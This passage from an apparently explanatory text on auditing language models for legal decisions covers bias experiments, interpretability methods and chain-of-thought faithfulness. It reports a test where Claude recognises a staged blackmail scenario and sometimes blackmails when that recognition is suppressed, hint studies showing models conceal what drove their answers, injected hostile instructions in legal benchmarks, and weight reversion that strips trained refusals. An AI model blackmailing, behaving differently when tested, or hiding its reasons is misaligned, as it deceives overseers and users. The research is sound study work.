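A *factorial experiment* varies several features of a case independently, so that every combination occurs. The four trampoline prompts, with or without the definition and with or without the detail, form a 2 × 2 factorial experiment. A feature's *main effect* is its average effect over all settings of the other features. With two features, this equals the Shapley value, which is 0.34 for the definition and 0.16 for the detail. The experiment also measures the *interaction*, which is how much one feature's effect depends on the other. Here the interaction is −0.28, the overlap between the two parts.

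With 20 runs of each of the four prompts, all 80 runs help estimate both main effects. The main effect of the definition compares two groups of 40 runs, and the main effect of the detail compares the same runs grouped differently. Applying the design to many cases has a larger benefit, because it then estimates what generally influences a model's decisions, which no ablation of a single prompt can do.

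*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* collected 2,304 responses to sexual assault cases that varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations (one or five) and the delay before reporting (5, 20 or 35 years). These features make 24 combinations. If the responses were evenly divided, each combination got 96 and each race 1,152. That is enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points in guilty verdicts between the races, but a comparison between two single combinations could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. The choice of outcome also mattered, because a feature could shift the ratings of guilt without changing many verdicts. The models rated guilt as more probable than human participants did (63.6 against 58.8 out of 100), yet they returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of responses, against 49% for the humans.

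### Judge AI

Legal scholars have also tried this design on real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. They independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, yet the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

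*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy didn't. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) had compared 91 elite law students with the original 31 judges, and the model resembled the students. According to *Study*, a Tech.co news report, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%.

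Posner and Saran also tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their blog summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, concludes that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts can't establish that, because the tendency could just as well come from the training texts or from later training on how to answer.

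The claim that judges, unlike the model, have a feeling for the person in front of them depends heavily on one small study. It had 31 judges, and about 15 saw each defendant, so the margin of error on either effect is up to 35 percentage points. The sympathy effect is larger than that, but the study could easily have missed an effect of precedent as large as 20 points. Later experiments support the finding on precedent but not the one on sympathy. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and varied the law, its form (a fixed rule or a flexible standard) and sympathy. It found at best weak evidence that the law mattered, and no evidence that sympathy did.

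The findings about the model have held up better. Posner has since repeated the car accident experiment, in which the judge must choose which state's law applies, with newer models, including GPT-5. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on his April 2026 lecture, describes the models as applying the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. The evidence still comes from only two cases. Thousands of runs could measure a model's response to those texts very precisely without showing how it treats sympathy in, say, an eviction case.

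A factorial experiment also can't show which features ought to matter. Spamann and Klöhn describe the effect of sympathy as bias. Posner and Saran suspect that letting sympathy influence a decision is part of good judging, and infer that the model is a worse judge than the human judges because it decides like a student. This inference assumes that experienced judges decide this kind of appeal better than students do, which the experiment didn't test.

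Other studies compare whole patterns of effects in models with those in ordinary people. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, reran three published studies of negligence, consent and contracts with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models, like the human participants, gave more weight to common practice than to costs and benefits when judging negligence. But Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as simulated jurors and concluded that the models do not faithfully reproduce how jurors reason. Both results can be right, since a model can respond to a feature as people do on average but reason differently.

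### Changing what should not matter

Audits for discrimination use the same logic. The researcher changes a feature that the law treats as irrelevant, such as the defendant's name or way of speaking, and keeps everything else fixed. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues did this with dialect in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024). They gave five models, including GPT-4, a defendant's statement in either African American English or standard American English and asked for a verdict. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When asked to sentence a murderer to life or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

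Detecting a gap of 6.6 points with 80% power takes about 800 independent verdicts per dialect, so a lawyer who tried a dozen prompts would almost certainly miss it. The models received only the statement as evidence. A real case file contains much more, which might weaken the effect of dialect. Current models may also behave differently.

When an audit changes the name in a prompt to test for bias by race or gender, any single name also hints at age, class and region. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko therefore used many names in *What's in a Name?* (2024), across 42 prompt templates that asked for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. Names associated with Black women got the least favourable results overall. Using many templates makes it less likely that this result comes from one odd wording.

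Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. If an audit runs each version 20 times and finds no significant difference, the true gap could still be 25 points or more. The auditor should state in advance what gap would be tolerable, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. For a model that answers "covered" 70% of the time, the auditor needs about 650 runs per version just to shrink the margin of error to 5 points.

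### Changing what should

A model that gave every defendant the same verdict would pass every such audit. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, therefore test for both properties. Their test makes some edits that alter the correct legal result and others that leave it alone. For a model $f$, a case $x$ and an edited version $\tau(x)$, they define

$$\text{invariance} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) = f(\tau(x))\}\big] \qquad \text{change alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau(x)) \neq f(x)\}\big]$$

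The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits after which the answer stays the same. Change alignment is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. In Snell's case, his name should be irrelevant and his "No" on the application should be relevant.

The task is to name the articles of Chinese criminal law that apply to a case. The test includes 8,000 pairs of short cases. In one pair, the edited version of a bribery case adds that the suspect surrendered voluntarily, so the answer should now include the article on surrender. A switch to the wrong article would also raise the change alignment score, so Chen and colleagues separately report how often the new list is exactly right. After relevant edits, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right list in 69% of cases, and their own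 system, LexGuard, did so in 77%. LexGuard has one model argue for the prosecution and one for the defence, then uses a logic program to check which articles' conditions are met.

The irrelevant changes were additions of hostile text, such as a fabricated authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. GPT-5.2 kept the same list of articles in only 5.7% of pairs, and LexGuard in 26%. These low figures are hard to interpret, partly because a case in one of the collections involves four or five articles on average, and a change in any of them counts as a failure. The paper also doesn't mention repeated runs, so some of the changes in the lists may be ordinary run-to-run variance.

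The trampoline model answers "covered" in 70% of runs, so two runs of an identical prompt agree 58% of the time. An edit with no effect would score 0.58 on invariance or, if wrongly labelled as relevant, 0.42 on change alignment. Even an edit that correctly lowered the share of "covered" verdicts from 70% to 5% would change the verdict in only 68% of pairs. To separate an edit's effect from chance, researchers can run the original and edited versions many times each and compare the shares of "covered" verdicts, or at least report how often runs of the unedited case agree.

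The breakdown by type of attack is weaker still. It has only 30 to 38 pairs per type, and LexGuard got between 5% and 11% of them exactly right before any attack. One type has a reported success rate of 100%, apparently because all three answers that had been correct became wrong. The breakdown also doesn't fit the overall result, in which LexGuard got 15.7% of pairs right both before and after an attack, because it got at most 5.7% of the pairs of any type right under attack. The two-sided test is a good idea and probably the right one for legal use, but these numbers are not yet much evidence of how well any model passes it.

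### What edited cases leave open

An edit seldom changes only one thing. Chen and colleagues' bribery example adds an intermediary and a benefit along with the surrender, so a changed answer can't be traced to any one of them. A factorial version, which would test the three additions in every combination, would separate their effects. Edited texts can also be unlike anything a court would see. The short cases in that test average 135 Chinese characters, while the facts in one of the collections of real judgments average 889. Similarly, if dialect is added to a formal witness statement, the model may react to how unusual it is there rather than to the dialect itself, because a lawyer would normally have removed it.

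A published experiment may also be in the model's training data. Liu (2026) tested whether a victim's virtue or a defendant's prestige affects the sentences that five models suggest, and altered the stories from earlier studies to prevent the models from recalling them. Recall is less of a worry in *Judge AI*, because a model that had learned the judges' published results would presumably have imitated them, and the model tested there did not.

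An average effect can hide larger effects in individual cases. If a defendant's name raises the probability of conviction by 30 percentage points in half of the cases and lowers it by 30 points in the other half, the average effect is zero. To detect these effects, a researcher needs enough runs per case to estimate the effect in each case separately.

Even a precise estimate for one prompt doesn't show what caused a particular answer. Suppose Snell's lawyer has one answer that says "covered" and asks whether the model would have said so without the definition. The model says "covered" in 70% of runs with the definition and 50% without it, so the definition must have changed the verdict in at least (0.70 − 0.50)/0.70, or 29%, of the "covered" answers given with it. The share could be as high as 71% if the definition also changes some answers from "covered" to "not covered", partly offsetting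 the increase. More runs would not narrow this range, because they measure how often each verdict occurs, not what the same random draws would have produced from the other prompt.

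## What inside the model, or in its training data, drove the answer?

Changing Snell's "No" to "Yes" and counting the verdicts can show whether the application form affects the answer, but not how a model reaches "not covered". The model may have combined the form with the Alabama rule, or it may have been trained on the Eleventh Circuit's opinion and reproduced the result. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a simpler case in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast interview. A model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas may have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or that exact question may have been in its training data. Both routes lead to the same answer, so questioning the model won't show which one it took.

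Someone who has the model's weights can follow the computation from the prompt to the answer. A pattern found there may be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer, so researchers also change the pattern and check whether the answer changes.

### Copying an activation

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose an open model gives its verdict in the first token and leans toward coverage more strongly than the model in the earlier examples. The original prompt defines landscaping as "altering the visible features of land", and an altered prompt of the same length defines it as "planting and tending vegetation on land". The measure is the model's score for "covered" minus its score for "not covered", before the temperature formula turns them into probabilities.

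1. Run the original prompt and save all its activations. The measure is 2.0.
2. Run the altered prompt. The measure is −1.0.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but at one layer and one token (say layer 15, at the last word of the definition) overwrite the activation with the saved one. The later layers continue from there, and the measure comes out at 1.4.

The share of the gap that this one activation recovers is

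$$\frac{1.4 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.4}{3.0} = 80\%$$

The copied activation must have caused the rise, because everything else in the third run came from the altered prompt. But the share of the gap that the patch recovers depends on the scale. If these were the only two possible answers, the three measures would correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.80 for "covered" at a temperature of 1. On that scale, the same patch would recover 87% of the gap.

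The percentages for different activations don't add up to 100. Information about the definition passes through many layers, so a patch at layer 15 and another at layer 20 might each recover 80%. The reverse experiment copies an activation from the altered run into the original one and measures how far the score falls. The score may hardly fall if the model has already carried information about the definition over to other words. The same overlap made the results of leave-one-out ablation misleading.

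The choice of altered prompt also limits what patching can find. Both prompts here call Snell a landscaper, so comparing them won't show how much that word contributes to the lean.

### Thousands of places to look

Each patch requires a separate run of the model. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 500 tokens has 16,000 places to patch, even before anyone divides the layers into smaller parts. Parts can also work together, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*, so a complete account of $n$ parts would take $2^n$ runs, or about a trillion runs for 40 parts.

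Gradients provide a faster estimate. One backward pass gives the slope of the measure with respect to every activation, and multiplying a slope by the difference between the two saved activations predicts the effect of a patch:

$$\text{predicted change} = (h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{altered}}) \times \text{slope}$$

Suppose the activation is a single number, 3 in the original run and 1 in the altered run, and the slope in the altered run is 0.4. The predicted rise is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, but the actual rise is 2.4 because the slope gets steeper between 1 and 3. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points. Arora and colleagues compared rankings from several methods and found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with the better methods mainly about *MLP blocks*, the parts of a layer that process each token's numbers separately, and largely agreed with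 them about *attention heads*, which move information between tokens.

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns a ranking of the parts. Every part $i$ has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At each training step, the program draws a random budget $k$ and gives each part a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i + c_k)}}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

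The constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to the budget. A part with weight 1 keeps its normal value, a part with weight 0 gets its value from the altered prompt, and a part with a weight in between gets a blend of the two. The program then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer as well as possible. If three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives them weights of about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of 2 gives them about 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41. Every weight rises with the budget, so each smaller selection fits inside the next larger one, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

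On a public benchmark for this task, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The score is the recovered share, calculated in the same way as the 80% above and averaged over selections of different sizes. Full recovery at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that many selections push the answer much further than the whole model does. This makes a high score a poor guide for anyone who wants to know why a model leans 70% toward "covered" and not 99%. Arora and colleagues recognise this flaw and add a second measure, which counts how often a selection still favours the right answer and gives more weight to small selections. On that measure, their method beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on how finely they divide the model. The tasks are short and formulaic, such as simple sums and multiple-choice questions, and the largest model has 8 billion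 parameters.

The resulting scores describe a whole collection of prompts. Arora and colleagues leave scores for individual prompts to future work, so the method can't yet identify which parts mattered for Snell's prompt.

They also apply it to weights, by comparing a model before and after the additional training that turns it into a chatbot. Restoring 1% to 2% of the weights to their earlier values largely removed the model's trained refusal of certain requests and left most other abilities intact. A similar experiment could test Posner and Saran's claim, in a blog summary, that GPT-4o's legal formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. If restoring a small share of the weights made a chatbot respond to sympathy, the later training would be the more likely source of the formalism. The experiment needs both versions of the model, and OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4o.

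### Features and graphs

Knowing that layer 15 matters doesn't tell a lawyer what the model computes there. The individual numbers in an activation usually have no single meaning, because, as Batson explains, the meaning lies mostly in patterns across many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i a_i d_i + \text{error}$$

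Each pattern $d_i$ is a *feature*, and $a_i$ is how strongly it is active. Training penalises active features, so most of the $a_i$ are zero for any given token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found a feature for the tennis player Serena Williams.

The error term is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture, and it can matter. Suppose someone repeats the patching experiment but copies only the part that the dictionary rebuilds, and the measure rises to 0.8 instead of 1.4. The features then recover 60% of the gap, and a quarter of the patch's effect comes from the error term, which no feature describes. Arora and colleagues therefore give the error its own attribution score.

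An *attribution graph* connects the features that are active on one prompt and estimates how much each one raised or lowered the others, tracing these effects through to the answer. Batson's team used these graphs to study how Claude writes a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Batson had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line.

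To check that this was a plan and not a by-product, the team switched the "rabbit" feature off. The model then wrote a line that ended in "habit". Inserting "green" at the same point produced a line that ended in "green". Adding a feature in this way is *steering*:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the feature and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Inserting "green" shows that the model uses a planned word if it has one, whereas switching "rabbit" off shows that it was using that word in this line. Similarly, if steering toward "playground equipment" makes a model deny Snell's claim, that doesn't prove the same concept was involved when the model denied the claim without steering.

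Almost any large enough change inside a model can disrupt its answer, so researchers compare targeted changes with random ones. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), Eidt and Feldhus found that removing the features and paths their graphs marked as important changed the answer's probability much more than removing random ones.

The graphs still have large gaps. They describe a simplified copy of the model, and researchers guess the features' labels from examples. The prompts in the Anthropic work were about 100 tokens long. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Batson, said that law professors upload whole essays, and an insurance policy is even longer.

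A graph is also hard to read, so Eidt and Feldhus had a second AI model describe their charts in plain language. An automated check confirmed 87% to 100% of the factual claims in these descriptions, depending on the type of chart. The check compares the description with the chart's data, so it doesn't test whether the chart represents the model correctly. The AI model that wrote the descriptions also checked their less clear-cut claims. The 18 computer science students who tried the system answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, which is encouraging for courtroom use, but only if the underlying analysis is sound.

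### Concepts that the model could put into words

The most ambitious recent work comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, look for concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from a table of slopes for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

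Each slope measures how a small change in the activation at token $t$ affects the final layer, at the same token or any later token $t'$. Averaging the slopes over many positions in 1,000 prompts removes whatever is peculiar to one of them. Combining the table with the model's output step gives, for each token in the vocabulary, the pattern that on average makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The lens then lists the tokens whose patterns are strongest at a given point.

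For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

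To test whether these patterns are special, the researchers also located each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. The lens patterns made up only 10% to 15% of the variance of what this method found, yet swapping just that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the lens patterns. A method that looks for the largest trace of a concept could therefore mostly identify activity that does little to produce the answer.

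Another experiment showed that a concept can appear in such a list without influencing the output. The model received a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. The swap also changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. So if "playground" appeared in the lens while a model considered Snell's claim, that alone wouldn't show that the concept influenced the verdict. To find out, someone would have to swap "playground" for another concept and check whether the verdict changed.

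Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. It covers only concepts with a single-token name, which limits its use in law, where "ordinary meaning" and "physical restraint" each take at least two tokens. It lists concepts without the relations between them, so "insurer", "duty" and "breach" could appear together without showing who breached what. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will use these patterns and which will bypass them, as continuing the Spanish passage did.

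Anthropic studied its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but it released code that works on open models. It also invited comments from outside researchers. The introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. His replication makes it less likely that the basic effect is specific to Claude.

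One finding bears on the audits and factorial experiments that legal scholars run with invented cases. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads staged office emails that give it a motive and an opportunity for blackmail. The words "fake" and "fictional" appear in the lens before the model writes anything, and it never threatens blackmail. With the internal patterns for those words switched off, it sometimes does. A model that treats invented defendants equally may also do so partly because it recognises a test, and the audit would then overstate how fairly it treats real defendants.

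### From the prompt or from memory?

A probe might show whether "not covered" comes from Snell's form or from the remembered opinion. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A simple probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, first posted in February 2026, Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. To get examples in which only one source was available, they took passages from Wikipedia, picked out names, and tested whether each model could supply a name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence about it from memory. If it couldn't, they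 left the name in, so the model had to get it from the prompt.

On new examples of this kind, probes that combined several layers had an F1 score of about 0.92 at the first token of the answer, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A classifier given only the words scored 0.65 to 0.67, so some of the probes' performance may reflect differences between the passages. On two standard sets of questions, accuracy was between 92% and 99%, but those tests were easier than they sound because every question in one set came with a passage and no question in the other did.

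Scores were lower on harder tests. When the prompt contradicted the model's memory, F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer word for word, the simple probe scored 0.72 and a more complex one scored 0.54, close to guessing. When the answer could have come from either the prompt or the model's memory, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the prompt. Brink and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models rely more on the prompt, but nobody knows the true source of those answers, so the probe could also be biased toward the prompt.

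These error rates matter most when one source is rare. Suppose 90 of 100 answers come from the prompt and 10 from memory, and a probe that flags answers from memory is right 80% of the time about each kind. It will correctly flag 8 of the 10 answers from memory and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 from the prompt, so fewer than a third of the answers it flags will be from memory.

The probes also learned from names, whereas a legal verdict usually combines remembered knowledge with facts in the prompt. Brink and colleagues say that legal text still needs testing. And a probe detects information in the activations that the model may not use, as the Spanish passage showed. Still, a flag for "memory" would be a good reason to change the decisive fact in the prompt and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

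### Measuring the effect of a training text

If a model did answer from memory, the next step is to find the texts behind it. The effect of a training text $z$ has the same definition as the effect of a sentence in the prompt:

$$\Delta(z) = P(\text{covered}\mid\text{trained on everything}) - P(\text{covered}\mid\text{trained without } z)$$

The direct way to measure this is to train the model again without the text. Training involves chance too, because developers start from random weights and shuffle the texts, so two models trained on the same texts will differ a little. Suppose the probability of "covered" varies between such models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and leaving out all insurance glossaries lowers it by 0.04. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes

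$$7.84 \times \frac{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}{0.04^2} \approx 25$$

complete trainings of each version. That is feasible for a small research model and hopeless for a commercial one.

*Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining:

$$f_{\text{without } z} - f_{\text{with } z} \approx \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_z$$

Here $L_z$ is the model's prediction error on the text $z$, and its gradient shows how the text pulled on the weights during training. $H$ measures how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights, which determines how far the weights would move without the text's pull. The gradient of $f$ converts that movement into a change in the answer.

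A model with one weight is enough to test the formula. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its error on each number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$. Full training brings the weight $w$ to their average, 5. Without the 9, $w$ would end at 3, so the true effect of removing the 9 is −2. The formula gives (5 − 9)/3 = −1.33. The gap between the formula's estimate and the true effect shrinks as the data grow, and with a thousand numbers it would be about 0.1% of the true effect.

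$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and researchers have to use a rough approximation. The formula also assumes that training continued until the error reached its minimum, but developers usually stop training large models earlier.

Some methods therefore *differentiate through training*. They treat training as one long calculation and work backward through every step, from the answer to the weight each text received. In the small example, suppose $w$ starts at zero and training stops after two steps, each of which moves $w$ by a tenth of the total gradient. Then $w$ ends at 2.55, and without the 9 it would have ended at 1.08.

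| Estimated effect of removing the 9 | Full training | Two steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Training again without it | −2.00 | −1.47 |
| Influence function | −1.33 | −2.15 |
| Differentiating through training | −1.33 | −1.38 |

The two shortcuts agree after full training. After only two training steps, the influence function overstates the effect by almost half, while differentiating through training comes close to the true effect. But differentiating through training requires going back through every step of the original training, with the weights as they were at the time, which takes more computing than the training itself.

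Duplicates cause the same problem for both shortcuts as for leave-one-out ablation. If a thousand websites copy one definition of landscaping, measuring the definition's influence requires removing all the copies together.

### A text that resembles the answer

Searching the training data takes far less computation. Eidt and Feldhus's system does this for OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training texts. It turns the user's prompt into a list of numbers, compares that list with ones computed in advance for the training documents, and shows the documents that match most closely. The feature is called "influence tracing", but it measures only how similar the documents are to the prompt and doesn't use the model's weights or its answer. The search would therefore return the same documents for two models trained on the same texts, even if they gave opposite verdicts on the trampoline.

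A search for the exact words of an answer is more specific, but it has the same weakness. Even if the Eleventh Circuit's opinion turns up in the training data of a model that answers "not covered", the model might have given the same answer if trained without the opinion, because the form and the Alabama rule are in the prompt. The texts that caused an answer may also look nothing like it. A model could learn from ten thousand lawn care advertisements that landscaping is about plants, even if none of them mentions a trampoline or an insurer.

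A search of the training data is better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. If the complete training data contain no account of Snell's case in any wording, the model can't have memorized one. The search has to cover paraphrases as well as exact matches, and include the texts from the later training that turned the model into a chatbot.

### The model as a witness to ordinary meaning

Newsom argues for consulting chatbots partly because they have learned from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so their answers should reflect how ordinary people use words. But the breadth of the training data shows only that everyday usage was available to the model. The model's answer is evidence of that usage only if the everyday texts helped cause it, and a search of the training data can't establish that they did.

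In *Deleon*, the chatbots' definitions may have come from the many published opinions in which judges have interpreted "physically restrained", rather than from ordinary usage. If so, Newsom was presenting the courts' own readings as evidence of what ordinary people mean. The models could also have built their definitions from dictionary entries for the separate words, which Newsom could have read himself.

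An experiment on a small open model could separate these causes. Researchers would sort the training texts that use a term into groups, such as everyday conversation, legal and insurance writing, and dictionaries, then retrain the model without each group in turn. Suppose the model's probability that installing a trampoline counts as landscaping is 0.70 with all the texts, 0.66 without the everyday texts and 0.45 without the legal and insurance texts. The answer would then depend mostly on specialist writing. If the two groups' figures were reversed, Newsom's argument would be much stronger. Researchers would also need to retrain the model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed, since losing any large part of its data could change a model's answers.

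The effect of later training needs a separate check. After its first training, a model continues texts much as people wrote them. Developers then train it further on answers they prefer, which could shift it toward tidy, cautious definitions that nobody would give in conversation. Where both versions are public, anyone can ask each the same question and compare the probabilities they assign to the possible answers, which takes very little computation compared with retraining.

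Even a good result would show only that everyday writing drove the answer. The people who write most of the text on the internet may not use words the way the average speaker does, so the weak match between models and the 1,338 survey respondents would still be a problem.

### What outsiders can examine

Most of these methods are unavailable for the chatbots that judges and lawyers actually use.

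| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Activation patching, features, graphs, steering, probes, the Jacobian lens | The model's weights |
| Attribution to changes in the weights | The weights before and after the later training |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training texts |
| Retraining, differentiating through training | The training texts, the training program and a great deal of computing |
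| Searching for similar texts | The training texts |

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish neither the weights nor the training texts of their leading models. A customer gets the answer and, with some models, the log-probabilities of its tokens. Open models such as Llama and Qwen come with their weights but usually not their training data. Only a few models, such as OLMo, come with both, and these are generally smaller and weaker than the commercial models.

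Experiments on an open model such as Llama can show that a method works, or that a certain kind of error occurs in models of this type. But these experiments, including patching, can't show what drove an answer from ChatGPT, because two models can give the same verdict for different reasons, and ChatGPT and Bard gave different verdicts on the trampoline question.

A company could run the tests itself or give an independent expert access to its model. If it ran them itself, others would have to trust its choice of altered prompts, which largely determines what patching can find. Either way, the company would need to have kept the exact version that produced the answer, and it may have updated the model several times before a dispute reaches court.

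### One run or all of them

Whether an explanation for one run holds for the others depends on when the verdict comes. If the verdict is the first token, the model does the same computation, apart from rounding, in all 20 runs of the trampoline prompt, and only the random draw separates the 14 "covered" runs from the 6 "not covered" runs. So if patching one run explains the 70% lean toward "covered", that explanation holds for all 20.

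When the model reasons before it answers, its runs take different paths. Suppose an expert takes one run that ends in "covered", patches an activation at the words "visible features of the land" in the model's reasoning, and recovers 80% of the gap. A run that began by defining landscaping as the care of plants may not contain those words, in which case the explanation can't apply to it. Two paths can also be close, as in the rhyming couplet, where both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. In another run, the model might well have written the other word.

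The expert can save the text of all 20 runs, feed each one back into the model and repeat the patch wherever there is a comparable passage. The expert should report the results run by run, because an average recovery of 50% could mean half the gap in every run, or all of it in ten runs and none in the other ten. This procedure keeps each run's reasoning fixed, so it misses effects that work through the reasoning. To include them, the expert has to patch the activations of the prompt, let the model write new reasoning each time, and count the verdicts. Detecting a change of 20 percentage points this way again takes about 90 runs of each version.

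An explanation can also fail to carry over to another prompt. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 30% of the two-step questions, although these were all of the same type. If someone rewords the trampoline prompt, the patch that recovered 80% may recover much less, even if the verdict stays the same.

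## Can the model's own explanation be trusted?

Someone who can't patch a commercial model's activations can still read the reasons it writes. Those reasons are evidence of what drove the verdict. The model computes both from the same prompt and with the same weights, so they often share causes. Reasons written after the verdict can't have caused it, but in a chain of thought the reasons come first, and the model computes the verdict partly from them.

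Neither order proves that the stated reason caused the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, and *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what caused the answer. A lawyer who reads an analysis of "landscaping" can judge only its plausibility, and a model can write equally sound analyses for opposite verdicts.

### Planting a hint

The standard test of faithfulness plants a cause that the researcher knows about.

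1. Ask a question many times and record how often each answer appears.
2. Add a hint toward one answer, such as "A senior partner thinks the claim is not covered", and ask again as many times.
3. If that answer becomes more common than chance can explain, check whether the explanations that reach it mention the hint.

Suppose the partner's opinion raises the number of "not covered" answers from 30 in 100 runs to 50, and 10 of those 50 explanations (20%) mention the partner. That 20% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model discloses the opinion's influence, because about 30 of the 50 runs would have come out "not covered" anyway. If the opinion never pushes an answer the other way, it changed about 20 verdicts. Anywhere from none to all 10 of the mentions could be among those 20, so the disclosure rate for changed verdicts could be anything from zero to 50%.

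In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that when a biasing feature of the prompt influenced models' answers, the models justified those answers without acknowledging the bias. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked the effect, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models, which mentioned relying on them less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Chua and Evans, also in 2025, found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though they used only one kind of hint on one set of questions. The two 2025 results are compatible, since a model can disclose more than its predecessors and still leave out most of the hints it uses. All the models tested in these four studies are now old.

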